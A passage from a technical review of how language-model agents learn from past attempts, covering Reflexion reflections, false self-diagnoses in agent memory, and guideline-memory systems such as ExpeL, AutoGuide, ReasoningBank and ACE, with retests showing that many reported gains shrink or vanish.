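The 16-point gain with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop (95% interval 8 to 25 points) is too large to put down to chance. Reflexion had failed on WebShop in 2023, so the new result shows that this failure was not a permanent limit of the method. But GLM-4.7-FlashX did slightly worse with reflections on both benchmarks, so a developer can't assume that a result with one model will carry over to another.

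Bai and colleagues also retested reflections on ALFWorld and HotpotQA, using GPT-4o-mini. After six attempts, the agent had solved 76.1% of the ALFWorld tasks with reflections and 74.6% without, a difference of two tasks. On HotpotQA, it reached 49% with reflections and 50% without after five attempts. Retrying without reflections solved 14 questions the agent had initially failed, whereas in 2023 it had solved none. These results suggest that much of the original advantage depended on agents that were unusually bad at retrying, though they don't prove the old figures wrong, because the model and set-up were different.

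The agents with and without reflections solved similar numbers of ALFWorld tasks, but not all the same ones. The agent with reflections solved 15 tasks that the other missed, and missed 13 that the other solved. In one pair of WebShop runs, the agent with reflections kept its account of the failure through all six attempts and never succeeded, while the agent without them tried a different product on its second attempt and succeeded.

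An agent may do better if it reads its notes before only some retries. Bai and colleagues tested this by hiding the notes at random. Hiding them a quarter of the time gave the best result on ALFWorld, 81.3%, but on HotpotQA no rate of hiding notes beat plain retries. Seeing the notes reduced exact repeats of an earlier action sequence on ALFWorld from 37.6% of retries to 10.9%, though most of the new sequences also failed.

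The paper's own method, VEX², prompts the model to list several ways forward after a failure and divide the remaining attempts among them. In one WebShop task, the agent had failed to buy a make-up foundation in the right shade. With five attempts left, the model planned to use three to look for a different product in that shade, two to recheck the current product's options, and none to repeat the same purchase. The next attempt succeeded. VEX² beat plain retries in all six settings, by between 1.6 and 17 points, though both gains with GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance. It needs testing by someone other than its inventors, but it addresses the problem in the WebShop example, where the agent used every remaining attempt on one explanation of a failure.

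These comparisons give each agent the same number of attempts but don't account for the money spent on writing and reading notes. Potamitis and Arora (2025) gave each method the same budget in *Are Retrials All You Need?*, and simple prompts with plain retries often did better than Reflexion. Potamitis and Arora did expect Reflexion to overtake the simpler methods on HumanEval with a larger budget.

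### When the diagnosis is false

Reflexion relies on the agent to work out why it failed. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, examined this assumption using public logs of Reflexion on ALFWorld, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and up to 15 attempts per task. The agent had written at least one reflection in 50 of the 134 tasks. For each of these tasks, they calculated the share of reflections that nearly copied an earlier one:

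$$\text{RRR} = \frac{\text{reflections at least 85\% similar to an earlier one}}{\text{all reflections after the first}}$$

In 16 of the 50 tasks, this "reflection repetition rate" was at least one half, and Dixit and colleagues call the memory in these tasks "frozen". None of the 121 reflections they checked named the object that the task was about. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the scaffold repeated the correct task before every attempt. Dixit and colleagues call this "memory confabulation", in which the agent stores a false account, acts on it, and then writes it again.

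Du describes how such an error can persist. An agent that wrongly concludes that a software call always fails will stop making the call, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. One remedy Du mentions is to require every reflection to cite specific events. Dixit and colleagues tried a similar requirement, using a prompt that made the agent quote the failed step before explaining the cause. The agent solved 2 of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, the same number as with no memory.

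The paper's main remedy is to have a small program do part of the diagnosis instead of the model. The program searches the trajectory for actions that got the reply "Nothing happens" and for actions repeated in a loop. The prompt lists these failures with the task and includes an instruction to explain them without inventing a new interpretation. With this change, 134 of 156 reflections named the right object, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The agent solved 3 of the 16 tasks. The extra one was to examine a mug with a desk lamp, the same instruction as in the 2023 example.

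The notes improved greatly, but the success rate barely changed. Part of the improvement is less impressive than it looks, because a model is likely to name the right object when the prompt has just restated the task. A reflection can also name the right object and still misjudge what went wrong. GPT-4o-mini named the right object in all 142 of its reflections without any remedy, yet it too solved only 2 of the 16 tasks.

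The evidence that false notes cause failures is weaker than the paper suggests. It rests on two tasks that took 7 and 8 attempts in the original logs. When Dixit and colleagues ran them again and wiped the memory before each attempt, the agent solved both on its first try. But a Reflexion agent has no notes on its first try either, so luck or some change in the set-up must explain why the first tries failed in the original runs and succeeded in the new ones. The later failures in the original runs did follow false notes, but this only suggests that the notes caused them.

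The paper's figures also conflict. It reports that the original agent needed 7.6 attempts on average to solve the 16 tasks, and its task-by-task list shows 12 of them solved in ten or fewer. Yet the paper also counts none as solved within ten. If the list is correct, the original agent did far better with its false notes than any later version did without them. It would also be odd for an agent to spend 14 attempts on a tomato and then succeed with a mug. A mismatch between the old logs and the task labels could explain both this pattern and the zero out of 121, so the zero should be treated with caution until someone checks the logs.

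Dixit and colleagues favour the explanation that vague feedback leads to bad diagnoses, and a comparison across benchmarks gives it some support. Memory was frozen in 55 of 67 WebShop tasks, where the agent learned only that it had failed, compared with 4 of 23 programming tasks, where a failed test showed which input went wrong. The tasks differ in many other ways, so feedback may not fully explain the difference.

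Newer models also struggle to correct a mistake after diagnosing it. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to supply trick questions for a psychological test without copying known ones. Three of the eight also judged the questions. Each model then reflected on its failures and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 85% of the failed second attempts failed in the same way as before. About 75% would have done so by chance, given how common each kind of failure was.

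In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads, wrongly reasoning that it was not in the existing tests. After reflecting, the model chose the same riddle again and gave the same justification.

Weatherhead and colleagues tested a plain retry and three kinds of written reflection, using a design from *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (2024). Keyword lists and step-by-step instructions did no better than the plain retry. An explanation of the error did better overall, but the advantage was not significant in six of the eight models when each was analyzed separately.

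### A short note or the full record?

A reflection is one way to carry information into the next attempt. The scaffold could also pass on the whole trajectory, which contains every fact in the reflection and many more.

In an experiment in *EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), agents scored much higher with written reflections than with transcripts of earlier rounds. The agents played each of six text adventure games several times in a row. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents that could not learn between rounds earned 11% of the possible points on average. Agents given full transcripts of earlier rounds earned 13%, those with a running summary 25%, and those with written reflections (the Reflexion method) 32%. The ranking and scores were almost the same with Claude Sonnet 4.

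This result is more favourable to reflections than the one from Bai and colleagues, and the scoring may be one reason. The study by He and colleagues averaged the points over all rounds, so a single lucky round counted for little. In *VRL-Bench*, one success in six attempts was enough, which favours trying different approaches. The games also award points along the way, so the writer of the reflections can see which actions earned them. Each round starts from the same position, so a fact such as where a key is hidden stays true in later rounds.

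Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, ran a cleaner ablation with a system called LaMer. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on series of three attempts at the same task, rewarding success in later attempts. They then varied what the agent carried over from one attempt to the next. The table gives the share of tasks solved within three attempts. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets.

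| Environment | With the reflection alone | With the trajectory alone | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 56.4% | 34.8% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 80.5% | 69.5% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | 92.8% | 89.3% | 89.1% |

The reflection alone worked best in all three environments, and adding the full record did not help. Jiang and colleagues suspect that a short note gives the agent more focused guidance.

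However, these agents had learned to write reflections through training that rewarded each one according to how well the next attempt went. Before training, the same model did slightly worse with Reflexion than with ReAct on all three tasks. On Sokoban, it solved 12.1% of the puzzles within three attempts with Reflexion and 12.5% with ReAct. The ablation therefore shows that a good reflection can replace the full record, but not that a model without this training will write good ones.

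*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern, also with trained agents. In a simple grid game, agents given a raw record of their first attempt instead of a reflection learned more slowly and ended with a lower reward. The paper also warns that when a model is poor at reflecting, or the environment is complex and partly random, stored reflections can carry early mistakes into later attempts.

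### Learning from what went well

Reflexion writes a note only after a failure. An agent that completes four of five steps and then fails may write about the fifth and lose track of what made the first four work. *Positive Experience Reflection for Agents in Interactive Text Environments* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2025) introduces Sweet&Sour, a system that also reflects on successes.

ScienceWorld, the test environment for Sweet&Sour, is a text simulator with 30 types of school science task, such as boiling water or finding out whether a fork conducts electricity. The simulator awards points for each subgoal. Whenever the agent earns some, Sweet&Sour prompts it to write down what worked and what general lesson follows, and the agent can use that reflection from the next step on. In one task, the agent has to find an animal and earns points for picking up a dove's egg. It then notes that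 an animal in an egg still counts as an animal. If it had picked up an axe instead, it would have reflected only after the attempt had failed.

| Average score out of 100 | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Large 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no reflections | 20.5 | 24.8 | 36.0 |
| Reflexion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 45.3 |
| Sweet&Sour, failures only | 24.6 | 31.1 | 44.9 |
| Sweet&Sour, successes only | 25.8 | 32.4 | 42.3 |
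| Sweet&Sour, complete | 32.5 | 44.6 | 54.6 |

The complete system did best with every model. Lippmann and colleagues conclude that reflections on successes are less effective than reflections on failures, but their scores support this only for GPT-4o. The two smaller models did slightly better with reflections on successes alone than with reflections on failures alone. This would make sense if weaker models are worse at explaining a failure than at describing something that worked.

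Reflexion also did much worse than ReAct on some tasks, which the averages don't show. With GPT-4o, it scored lower on 11 of the 30 tasks. It scored 24.7 against ReAct's 55.6 on a task about electrical power, and 3.4 against 25.3 on one about identifying stages of life. On a genetics task, Lippmann and colleagues saw Reflexion start well and then get stuck at its first error. They suggest that an agent with notes only about failures has nothing else to guide it at that point.

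Besides its positive tone, Sweet&Sour has the advantage of adding notes on successes during the attempt, each based on the simulator's confirmation that a subgoal is complete. When Lippmann and colleagues replaced its memory with a simpler one like that of earlier systems, the scores fell to 28.2, 38.5 and 48.7, so a good part of the gain came from how the system stored and delivered its notes. They did not compare Sweet&Sour with an agent that used the same number of attempts without notes. Many real tasks also have no simulator that awards points partway through, so the agent would have to decide for itself what had gone well.

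## How are guidelines made from past behaviour?

A language model reads records of past attempts and writes rules about what worked and what failed. The scaffold then adds some of those rules to the prompt for the next task. Because the rules have to hold for new tasks, designers have to decide which ones to keep, how general to make them and when to show them.

The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes single insights, such as "check the price before buying", from workflows, which list the steps of a routine in order. Both are made in much the same way.

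### One rule, from attempt to prompt

Suppose an agent answers questions using the admin pages of an online shop. One task asks how many orders a customer placed last year, and the correct answer is 34. This invented example goes through seven stages.

1. The scaffold collects trajectories. On its first attempt, the agent opens the customer's order list, counts 20 rows and answers 20. On a retry, it notices a link to a second page, opens it and answers 34.
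2. A program or a model labels each attempt as a success or a failure. In a benchmark, a program can compare each answer with the correct one. In real use, a model may have to judge from the trajectory alone, and it could easily accept 20 because nothing in the first trajectory looks wrong.
3. A model compares the two trajectories. They match until the order list appears, where one attempt answers and the other opens page 2.
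4. The model writes a rule: "Order lists show 20 rows per page. Open every page before counting."
5. The system merges, edits and deletes rules. Another task has produced a similar rule about product reviews, so the model combines the two: "Before counting the rows of any list, open every page." Later the agent follows this rule on a list with 150 pages and runs out of steps. The model edits the rule again: "If the page displays a total, use it. Otherwise open every page."
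6. The scaffold selects rules for a new task. When someone asks for the number of unpaid invoices, a search by similarity finds the counting rule and leaves out a rule about changing prices.
7. The scaffold inserts the selected rule into the prompt, and the agent reads it before its first action.

In symbols, with $\mathcal{G}$ as the memory bank of guidelines, the process is

$$\mathcal{G} \leftarrow \text{Update}(\mathcal{G}, \tau^{+}, \tau^{-}), \qquad M = \text{Select}(\mathcal{G}, x)$$

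Here $\tau^{+}$ is a successful trajectory, $\tau^{-}$ is a failed one, $x$ is the new task, and $M$ is the stored text that the agent reads while it works. Some systems learn from single trajectories instead of pairs.

An early mistake carries through to the prompt. If the judge wrongly accepts 20 as the answer, the model may write the guideline "Count the rows on the order list and answer", and the agent will then get the wrong total for every customer with more than 20 orders.

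### From one shared list to rules for each situation

ExpeL (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), short for "experiential learning", is an early system with all of these stages except the selection of rules. Its agent practised on training tasks, using Reflexion to retry each failed task up to three times. GPT-4 then received the current list of rules, along with either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task or a batch of successes from different tasks. It could add or edit a rule, or vote for or against one, with at most four changes per call.

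Each new rule started with an importance score of 2. An edit or a vote in favour raised the score by one, and a vote against lowered it by one. The program deleted a rule when its score reached zero.

One of the rules for ALFWorld was to consider how people normally use an object when searching for it, with the example that a pan is more likely to be on a stove burner than in a cabinet. In one task, an agent without the rules searched countertops, cabinets and drawers for a pan and failed. The agent with the rules started with the stove and found the pan on the second burner.

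At test time, the agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and had one attempt at each new task. Its success rate rose from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld and from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA. However, its prompt contained both the full list of rules and the most similar successful trajectories from training. It reached 50% on ALFWorld and 36% on HotpotQA with the rules alone, and 55% and 31% with the trajectories alone. The trajectories helped more with household chores, which depend on exact commands, while the rules helped more with answering questions.

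The gain also depended on having a stronger model write the rules. The HotpotQA score was 32% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them, so using GPT-4 accounted for seven of the 11 points. Adding the agent's reflections to the material GPT-4 drew the rules from lowered the score to 29%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that false statements in the reflections misled GPT-4. That would fit the false diagnoses that Dixit and colleagues later found in Reflexion logs.

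An ExpeL agent reads every rule before every action, including rules that don't apply. *AutoGuide* (Fu, Kim and colleagues, 2024) attaches each rule to a description of the situation in which it applies. It finds the first step where a successful and a failed attempt diverge, and a model describes the situation at that step, for example "on the Reddit main page". The model then writes a rule for that situation, such as which link to click to reach a particular forum.

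When the agent works on a new task, a model describes the current situation $c_t$ before every action, and the scaffold looks up the rules stored under that description. The selected text $M_t = \text{Select}(\mathcal{G}, c_t)$ therefore changes from step to step. In AutoGuide, the shop agent would only see the rule about opening every page when it was looking at a list with further pages.

On ALFWorld, again with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the agent succeeded in 54.5% of tasks without rules, 59.0% with ExpeL's rules and 79.1% with AutoGuide. On WebArena's forum tasks, with GPT-4 Turbo, the corresponding success rates were 8.0%, 21.8% and 47.1%. The benchmarks' own rewards showed which training attempts were better.

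The ALFWorld comparison gave AutoGuide an advantage. GPT-4 Turbo wrote AutoGuide's rules from 100 training tasks, while Fu and colleagues copied ExpeL's rules, which the older GPT-4 had written, from ExpeL's published appendix. Describing the situation before each action helped even without rules. On WebShop, the agent succeeded in 30% of tasks with neither descriptions nor rules, 36% with descriptions alone, 37% with rules selected without descriptions, and 46% with both.

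The WebShop success rate rose from 42% with one rule shown at a time to 47% with three, then fell to 43% with five. Irrelevant rules may also interfere with other notes. When the agent could retry WebShop tasks with Reflexion, it solved 51% of them without guidelines, 42% with ExpeL's shared list and 57% with AutoGuide.

### Guidelines without an answer key

ExpeL and AutoGuide learn from training tasks whose outcomes a benchmark reports. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) tried to do without such outcomes in *Agent Workflow Memory*. Their agent worked through the WebArena tasks one after another, starting with no stored workflows. After each task, a model judged whether the attempt had succeeded. If so, a model extracted workflows from it that the agent could use on later tasks.

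Each workflow has a short description and a series of steps, and each step describes the page, the reasoning and the action. The model replaces details with placeholders, so "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". Workflows can also build on one another. After the agent learned to find a place on a map by name, it used the same first steps in a longer workflow for finding the place's zip code.

With GPT-4, the agent completed 35.5% of the tasks, working from a simplified outline of each page. BrowserGym completed 15.0% with the same outline. When it also received each page's raw code, it completed 23.5%, the best previously published result for an agent without knowledge written specifically for these sites.

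WebArena generates many of its tasks from shared templates, so a workflow might only help with near copies of the task that produced it. Wang and colleagues tested this on a subset with one task per template. The agent with workflows completed 33.2% of these tasks, while BrowserGym, using the outline, completed 20.5%.

The gain on WebArena did not depend on a model writing the workflows. When Wang and colleagues instead used a simple program that removed duplicate trajectories and invalid steps from the successful attempts and stored the rest unchanged, the agent completed 35.6% of the tasks. On Mind2Web, which tests agents on tasks from many websites, the agent did slightly better with workflows written by a model, getting 45.1% of steps right against 43.4% with the program. On WebArena, at least, the agent seems to have benefited more from examples of success than from the general form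 of the workflows.

A fixed procedure can also fail when a page changes partway through. For example, typing "New York" into a flight-booking site may open a list of nearby airports. Wang and colleagues tested a version in which the agent could run a whole workflow as a single action, but such an action can't respond to the list. The agent used these actions in only 18.5% of tasks.

Agent Workflow Memory discards every attempt that the judge considers a failure. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also uses a model as the judge, but has a model write lessons from failures as well as successes. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content, and it describes a strategy instead of a sequence of clicks. The model draws strategies to repeat from successful attempts and mistakes to avoid from failed ones. The scaffold retrieves lessons from the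 most similar past tasks and adds new ones to the bank without merging them.

Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank on WebArena without its map site. The success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Agent Workflow Memory, run for comparison, raised the success rate by 3.6 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Flash but lowered it by 0.9 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, ReasoningBank added 4.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

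Most of the benefit came from successful attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 39.0% of the WebArena shopping tasks without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures, so including failures added about six tasks. Adding failures to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%, which makes sense because that system stores procedures to copy.

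The judge agreed with the true outcome on only 72.7% of the shopping tasks. The agent succeeded about half the time, so if the judge was equally likely to mislabel successes and failures, roughly a quarter of the attempts it labelled as successes were failures. To test the effect of such errors, Ouyang and colleagues started from the correct labels and flipped some at random. Success rates were similar when 70% to 90% of the labels were accurate, and highest when all were. Perhaps the errors had little effect in that range because many lessons describe how a website works, which the agent can learn even from a failed attempt labelled as a success. A lesson like "count the rows and answer" would be harmful if it came from such an attempt.

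Ouyang and colleagues also had the agent make five attempts at each task and compare them before writing lessons. This raised the WebArena result with Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.8% to 51.8%, but it required many more model calls.

### Editing the bank without erasing it

When a model updates a growing collection of guidelines by rewriting the whole text, it can delete most of them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, saw this happen on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps such as email and a file system. An earlier memory system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, had built up 18,282 tokens of notes, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model rewrote the notes in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent reached with no notes. Zhang and colleagues call this "context collapse".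 It is a single case, and even the full notes had improved accuracy by only three points.

Their own system, ACE, divides the work among three roles.

- The generator attempts the task and marks which existing entries were helpful or misleading.
- The reflector studies the attempt and extracts lessons, refining them over as many as five rounds.
- The curator turns the lessons into a small set of new or corrected entries.

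Ordinary code, not a model, then merges these entries into the collection. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often the generator marked it helpful or harmful. The code adds new entries, updates existing ones in place and removes near-duplicates by comparing their meanings. If the rule about opening every page failed on a list of 150 pages, ACE could correct that entry without changing the others.

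Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 for all three roles, so the agent had no help from a stronger model. The plain agent averaged 42.4% across AppWorld's four main scores. ACE raised this average by up to 17.1 points using only the results of running the agent's code, without access to correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues argue that models, unlike people, work better with long, detailed instructions than with short summaries. By contrast, AutoGuide's agent did worse with five rules than with three, but it used a much older model. The best length may also depend on the task. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) treats ACE's procedure as one of many possible procedures and has agents revise the procedure itself. The resulting texts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens across tasks. The paper reports that this method needed 4.8 times fewer trial runs than ACE to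 reach a higher accuracy on the training tasks.

### Strategy, recovery and efficiency tips

A successful attempt can still contain many unnecessary steps or a mistake that the agent corrected. A system that only labels attempts as successes or failures may overlook both. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) therefore extracts three types of tip. Its examples come from online shopping.

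| Type of tip | What happened in the attempt | Resulting advice |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The agent succeeded without errors | Check the cart, the address and the payment method before starting the checkout |
| Recovery | The checkout failed, and the agent fixed the problem | If the payment method is missing, add one before trying again |
| Efficiency | The agent removed items from the cart one by one | Empty the whole cart with a single command |

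The advice to use a displayed total instead of opening 150 pages would be an efficiency tip.

The system can also divide each attempt into smaller parts, such as logging in or retrieving a list. A tip about logging in to a music app can then help with a phone app. A model merges tips about the same part and, when two conflict, favours those from successful attempts. The system links each tip to the attempts that produced it, so a developer can trace bad advice. It labels attempts using test results when they exist, and otherwise infers the outcome from the agent's written reasoning.

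Fang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4.1 on AppWorld tasks that had not been used to produce tips. The share of completed tasks rose modestly, from 69.6% to 73.2%. AppWorld also groups its tasks into scenarios, usually with three variants each, and counts a scenario as complete only if the agent succeeds on every variant. The share of completed scenarios rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. Among the 21 hardest scenarios, the number completed rose from 4 (19.1%) to 10 (47.6%). The tips apparently made the agent more consistent across similar tasks, though the result for the hardest scenarios rests on very few cases.

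The benefit depended on how the scaffold selected tips. In one setting, which used tips only from the three most similar past tasks, the agent completed 66.7% of tasks and 48.2% of scenarios, slightly less than with no tips. With a stricter similarity requirement but no limit on the number of past tasks, it completed 72.0% of tasks and 62.5% of scenarios. It completed the most scenarios when a model chose the tips, which requires another model call for each task. Fang and colleagues did not test the three types of tip separately, so it is unclear which types helped.

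### The original results compared

The next table lists the main results that the designers reported for their own systems. The models, baselines and task sets differ, so the table is not a ranking.

| System | Model running the agent | Benchmark | Baseline | With guidelines | How the system knew what had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | ALFWorld | 40% | 59%, or 50% with rules alone | Simulator |
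| ExpeL, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | HotpotQA | 28% | 39%, or 36% with rules alone | Correct answers to the training questions |
| AutoGuide, 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | ALFWorld | 54.5% | 79.1% | Benchmark rewards on training tasks |
| Agent Workflow Memory, 2024 | GPT-4 | WebArena | 15.0% with the same page format, 23.5% with more page data | 35.5% | Model judge |
| ReasoningBank, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | WebArena without maps | 40.5% | 48.8% | Model judge |
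| ACE, 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | AppWorld, average of four scores | 42.4% | Up to 59.5% | Results of running code |
| Fang and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4.1 | AppWorld scenarios | 50.0% | 64.3% | Test results, or the agent's own reasoning |

The results from 2023 and 2024 are mainly of historical interest, because the models were much weaker than current ones and had more to gain from basic advice. Even though the ExpeL and AutoGuide papers both used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, their reported ALFWorld scores without rules differed by 14.5 points. AutoGuide's agent could take 50 actions per task and ExpeL's only 20, which may explain part of this gap.

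### Turning critiques into guidelines

A critique can also become a guideline if the scaffold stores it and uses it for later tasks. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (Hassell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on classification and question-answering tasks. A critic model received a question, the agent's answer and the correct answer. It first stated the correct answer, then explained it, then drew a more general lesson. The order mattered because earlier critics had sometimes kept defending a wrong answer after receiving the correct one.

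Hassell and colleagues either had the scaffold retrieve the critiques of the five most similar past questions or had a model condense all the critiques into a list of general advice. They compared both methods with a simpler one that retrieved five similar questions with their correct answers but no critiques. The table shows accuracy averaged over the study's seven data sets, which range from medical statements to predictions of which films a person has watched.

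| What the agent received | GPT-4o mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| Five similar questions with answers | 61.4% | 68.8% |
| The same, with critiques | 62.8% | 67.8% |
| General advice alone | 59.8% | 59.3% |
| Similar questions, critiques and general advice | 63.0% | 68.9% |

The general advice is the closest of these to a guideline. On its own, it did worse than similar questions with answers, and with o4-mini it did worse than no memory. Hassell and colleagues suggest that the summaries may have been too general, or correct but uninformative. A developer who already has labelled examples should probably try showing them to the agent before having a model turn them into advice.

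The largest gain over the simpler method was 24.8 points, on a task in which Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, had to put items in order according to several conditions. Its accuracy was 60.8% with similar questions and answers, and 85.6% when it also had critiques and advice from o4-mini. With its own critiques, Mixtral reached at most 73.2%, so about half of the gain depended on the stronger critic. As with ExpeL, some of the apparent benefit of memory came from the help of a better model.

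Stored critiques can also save money, because critiquing and revising every answer costs more each time, even when the agent keeps finding the same problem. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026), models wrote texts and received comments from a judge with a private list of grading criteria. The models could turn the comments into general notes, save them in files and read the relevant ones before the next task. For example, a complaint about one paragraph might become a principle for all writing of that type.

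Suppose critique and revision add a cost $r$ to every task, reading stored notes costs $m$ per task, and getting feedback and writing the notes costs $w$ once. Over $n$ tasks, the notes are cheaper when

$$n > \frac{w}{r-m}$$

With invented values of $r = 4{,}000$, $m = 500$ and $w = 7{,}000$ tokens, the notes break even after two tasks and save tokens from the third onwards. They save nothing if reading them takes as many tokens as a fresh critique.

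Gallego tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro on three tasks from each of five categories. After two rounds of feedback, the models with notes scored at least as high as they did when they critiqued and revised every text. On a longer series of 12 mixed tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78 with feedback and notes and 0.52 without either.

The samples are small, and a model judge assigned the scores. The version without feedback also could not learn the private criteria, some of which rewarded unusual features such as fragmented or poetic prose. The experiment therefore shows that notes can carry a reader's preferences from one task to the next, but not that the models became better at finding their own mistakes.

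### Advice and enforced rules

A model can read a guideline in its prompt and still not follow it. To enforce a rule, the scaffold can check each action and block any that breaks it. For example, the shop agent's scaffold could reject an answer to a counting question while the list still had unopened pages. This only works for rules that code can test, and "choose precise search terms" would be much harder to test than "open every page".

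In *Meta-Policy Reflexion*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared giving an agent rules only as advice with also checking its actions. The agent, built on Qwen3-32B, practised on 60 ALFWorld tasks for five rounds and turned its failures into rules. It then had one attempt at each of 74 other tasks, with the rules in its prompt. In one version, the scaffold also checked every action before running it. If an action was not allowed, the agent had to choose again or the scaffold used a safe default.

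The agent completed 87.8% of the 74 tasks with advice alone and 91.4% when the check was added, a difference of fewer than three tasks. An agent using Reflexion completed 86.9% of the same tasks after six rounds. The agent with rules therefore did about as well in one attempt as the Reflexion agent did in six, but Wu and colleagues don't report a one-attempt result without the rules.

In Wu and colleagues' method, the environment or the user defines which actions are allowed, and the agent's own rules are only advice. The extra gain from the check is therefore not evidence for enforcing rules that an agent has written itself. The check may have helped simply by stopping the agent from wasting steps on commands that ALFWorld would not accept.

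Wu and colleagues recommend that in high-stakes uses, people review learned rules before the scaffold enforces them. An agent can ignore a bad rule that is only advice. If the scaffold had enforced the first version of the shop agent's counting rule, the agent would have had to open all 150 pages even though the first page showed the total.

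## Do the gains from guidelines hold up when retested?

The gains mostly did not hold up for two of the best-known systems that write their own guidelines. When other researchers retested them on WebArena with a newer model, one produced no gain and the other a gain of about 1.5 percentage points. When the tasks came in a random order, both systems made the agent worse. Human-curated skills raised success rates far more, though on a benchmark built to favour them. One newer system, which tests each guideline before storing it, did very well in its designers' own experiments.

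### Three runs instead of one

The main retest is *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, an August 2026 study by Qinyuan Ye and colleagues at Salesforce. It covers Agent Workflow Memory, which stores routines from successful attempts, and ReasoningBank, which stores short lessons from successes and failures. The researchers tested both on WebArena, on 910 web tasks that also involve images (VisualWebArena), and on 267 tasks in customer-management software (SCUBA). GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, acted as the agent and wrote the guidelines.

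Each set-up ran three times, starting with an empty memory and adding to it after every task. The model that wrote the guidelines received the true score of each attempt, so mistakes by a model judge cannot explain a poor result.

The newer model and a better scaffold also gave the agent a stronger starting point. Without any memory, it completed 55.3% of the 684 WebArena tasks that Ouyang and colleagues had used, compared with the 53.9% that ReasoningBank originally completed with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the average success rates in the retest, with the tasks in their usual order.

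| Benchmark | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| VisualWebArena | 54.9% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| SCUBA | 29.7% | 28.0% | 31.1% |

Agent Workflow Memory did slightly worse than no memory on all three benchmarks, and ReasoningBank did slightly better. ReasoningBank's gain on WebArena had a p-value of 0.23, meaning that if memory had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 23% of the time. With six runs of each agent, the score was 54.2% without memory and 55.6% with ReasoningBank, and the p-value fell to 0.07. ReasoningBank may have a small real benefit, but it is far smaller than the 7.2-point gain reported in the original paper.

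The effects on individual sites were larger than the average effects. ReasoningBank raised the success rate on the shopping site from 45.8% to 52.8% and on the code-hosting site from 53.9% to 59.3%. It lowered the rate on the map site from 53.2% to 48.6% and on tasks that span several sites from 34.0% to 27.8%. With six runs, some of the gains and some of the losses were statistically significant.

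The experiment also shows that a single run is weak evidence. Without memory, the agent solved 65.4% of the WebArena tasks at least once in three runs, but only 43.3% in all three. On the code-hosting site, its best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart, as large as many gains reported for new methods. With ReasoningBank, the gap grew to 7.8 points.

Memory could increase this spread, because a lucky or unlucky early attempt changes what the agent reads for the rest of the run. The standard deviation between runs rose with memory in 17 of 24 cases, which covered 12 groups of tasks with each of two memory systems. But three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the pattern was weaker with other models. With ReasoningBank on WebArena, the spread rose in 7 of 12 cases for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, and in 5 of 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Runs clearly differ a lot, but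 it is less certain that memory increases the differences.

### The same tasks in a different order

Researchers usually run these benchmarks in order of task number, and the lower-numbered tasks tend to be easier. In two of the three sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the success rate without memory started at around 75% and dropped below 40% after task 150. An agent that learns as it goes can therefore collect reliable lessons from easy tasks before it reaches the hard ones. Real users are unlikely to send requests in that order.

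Ye and colleagues shuffled the WebArena tasks in two ways and again ran each system three times.

| System | Usual order | First shuffled order | Second shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

All four shuffled results are four to six points below the 54.8% the agent scored with no memory. Losses this large are unlikely to be due to chance, because the overall score without memory had a standard deviation of less than one point, judging by the spread on the individual sites.

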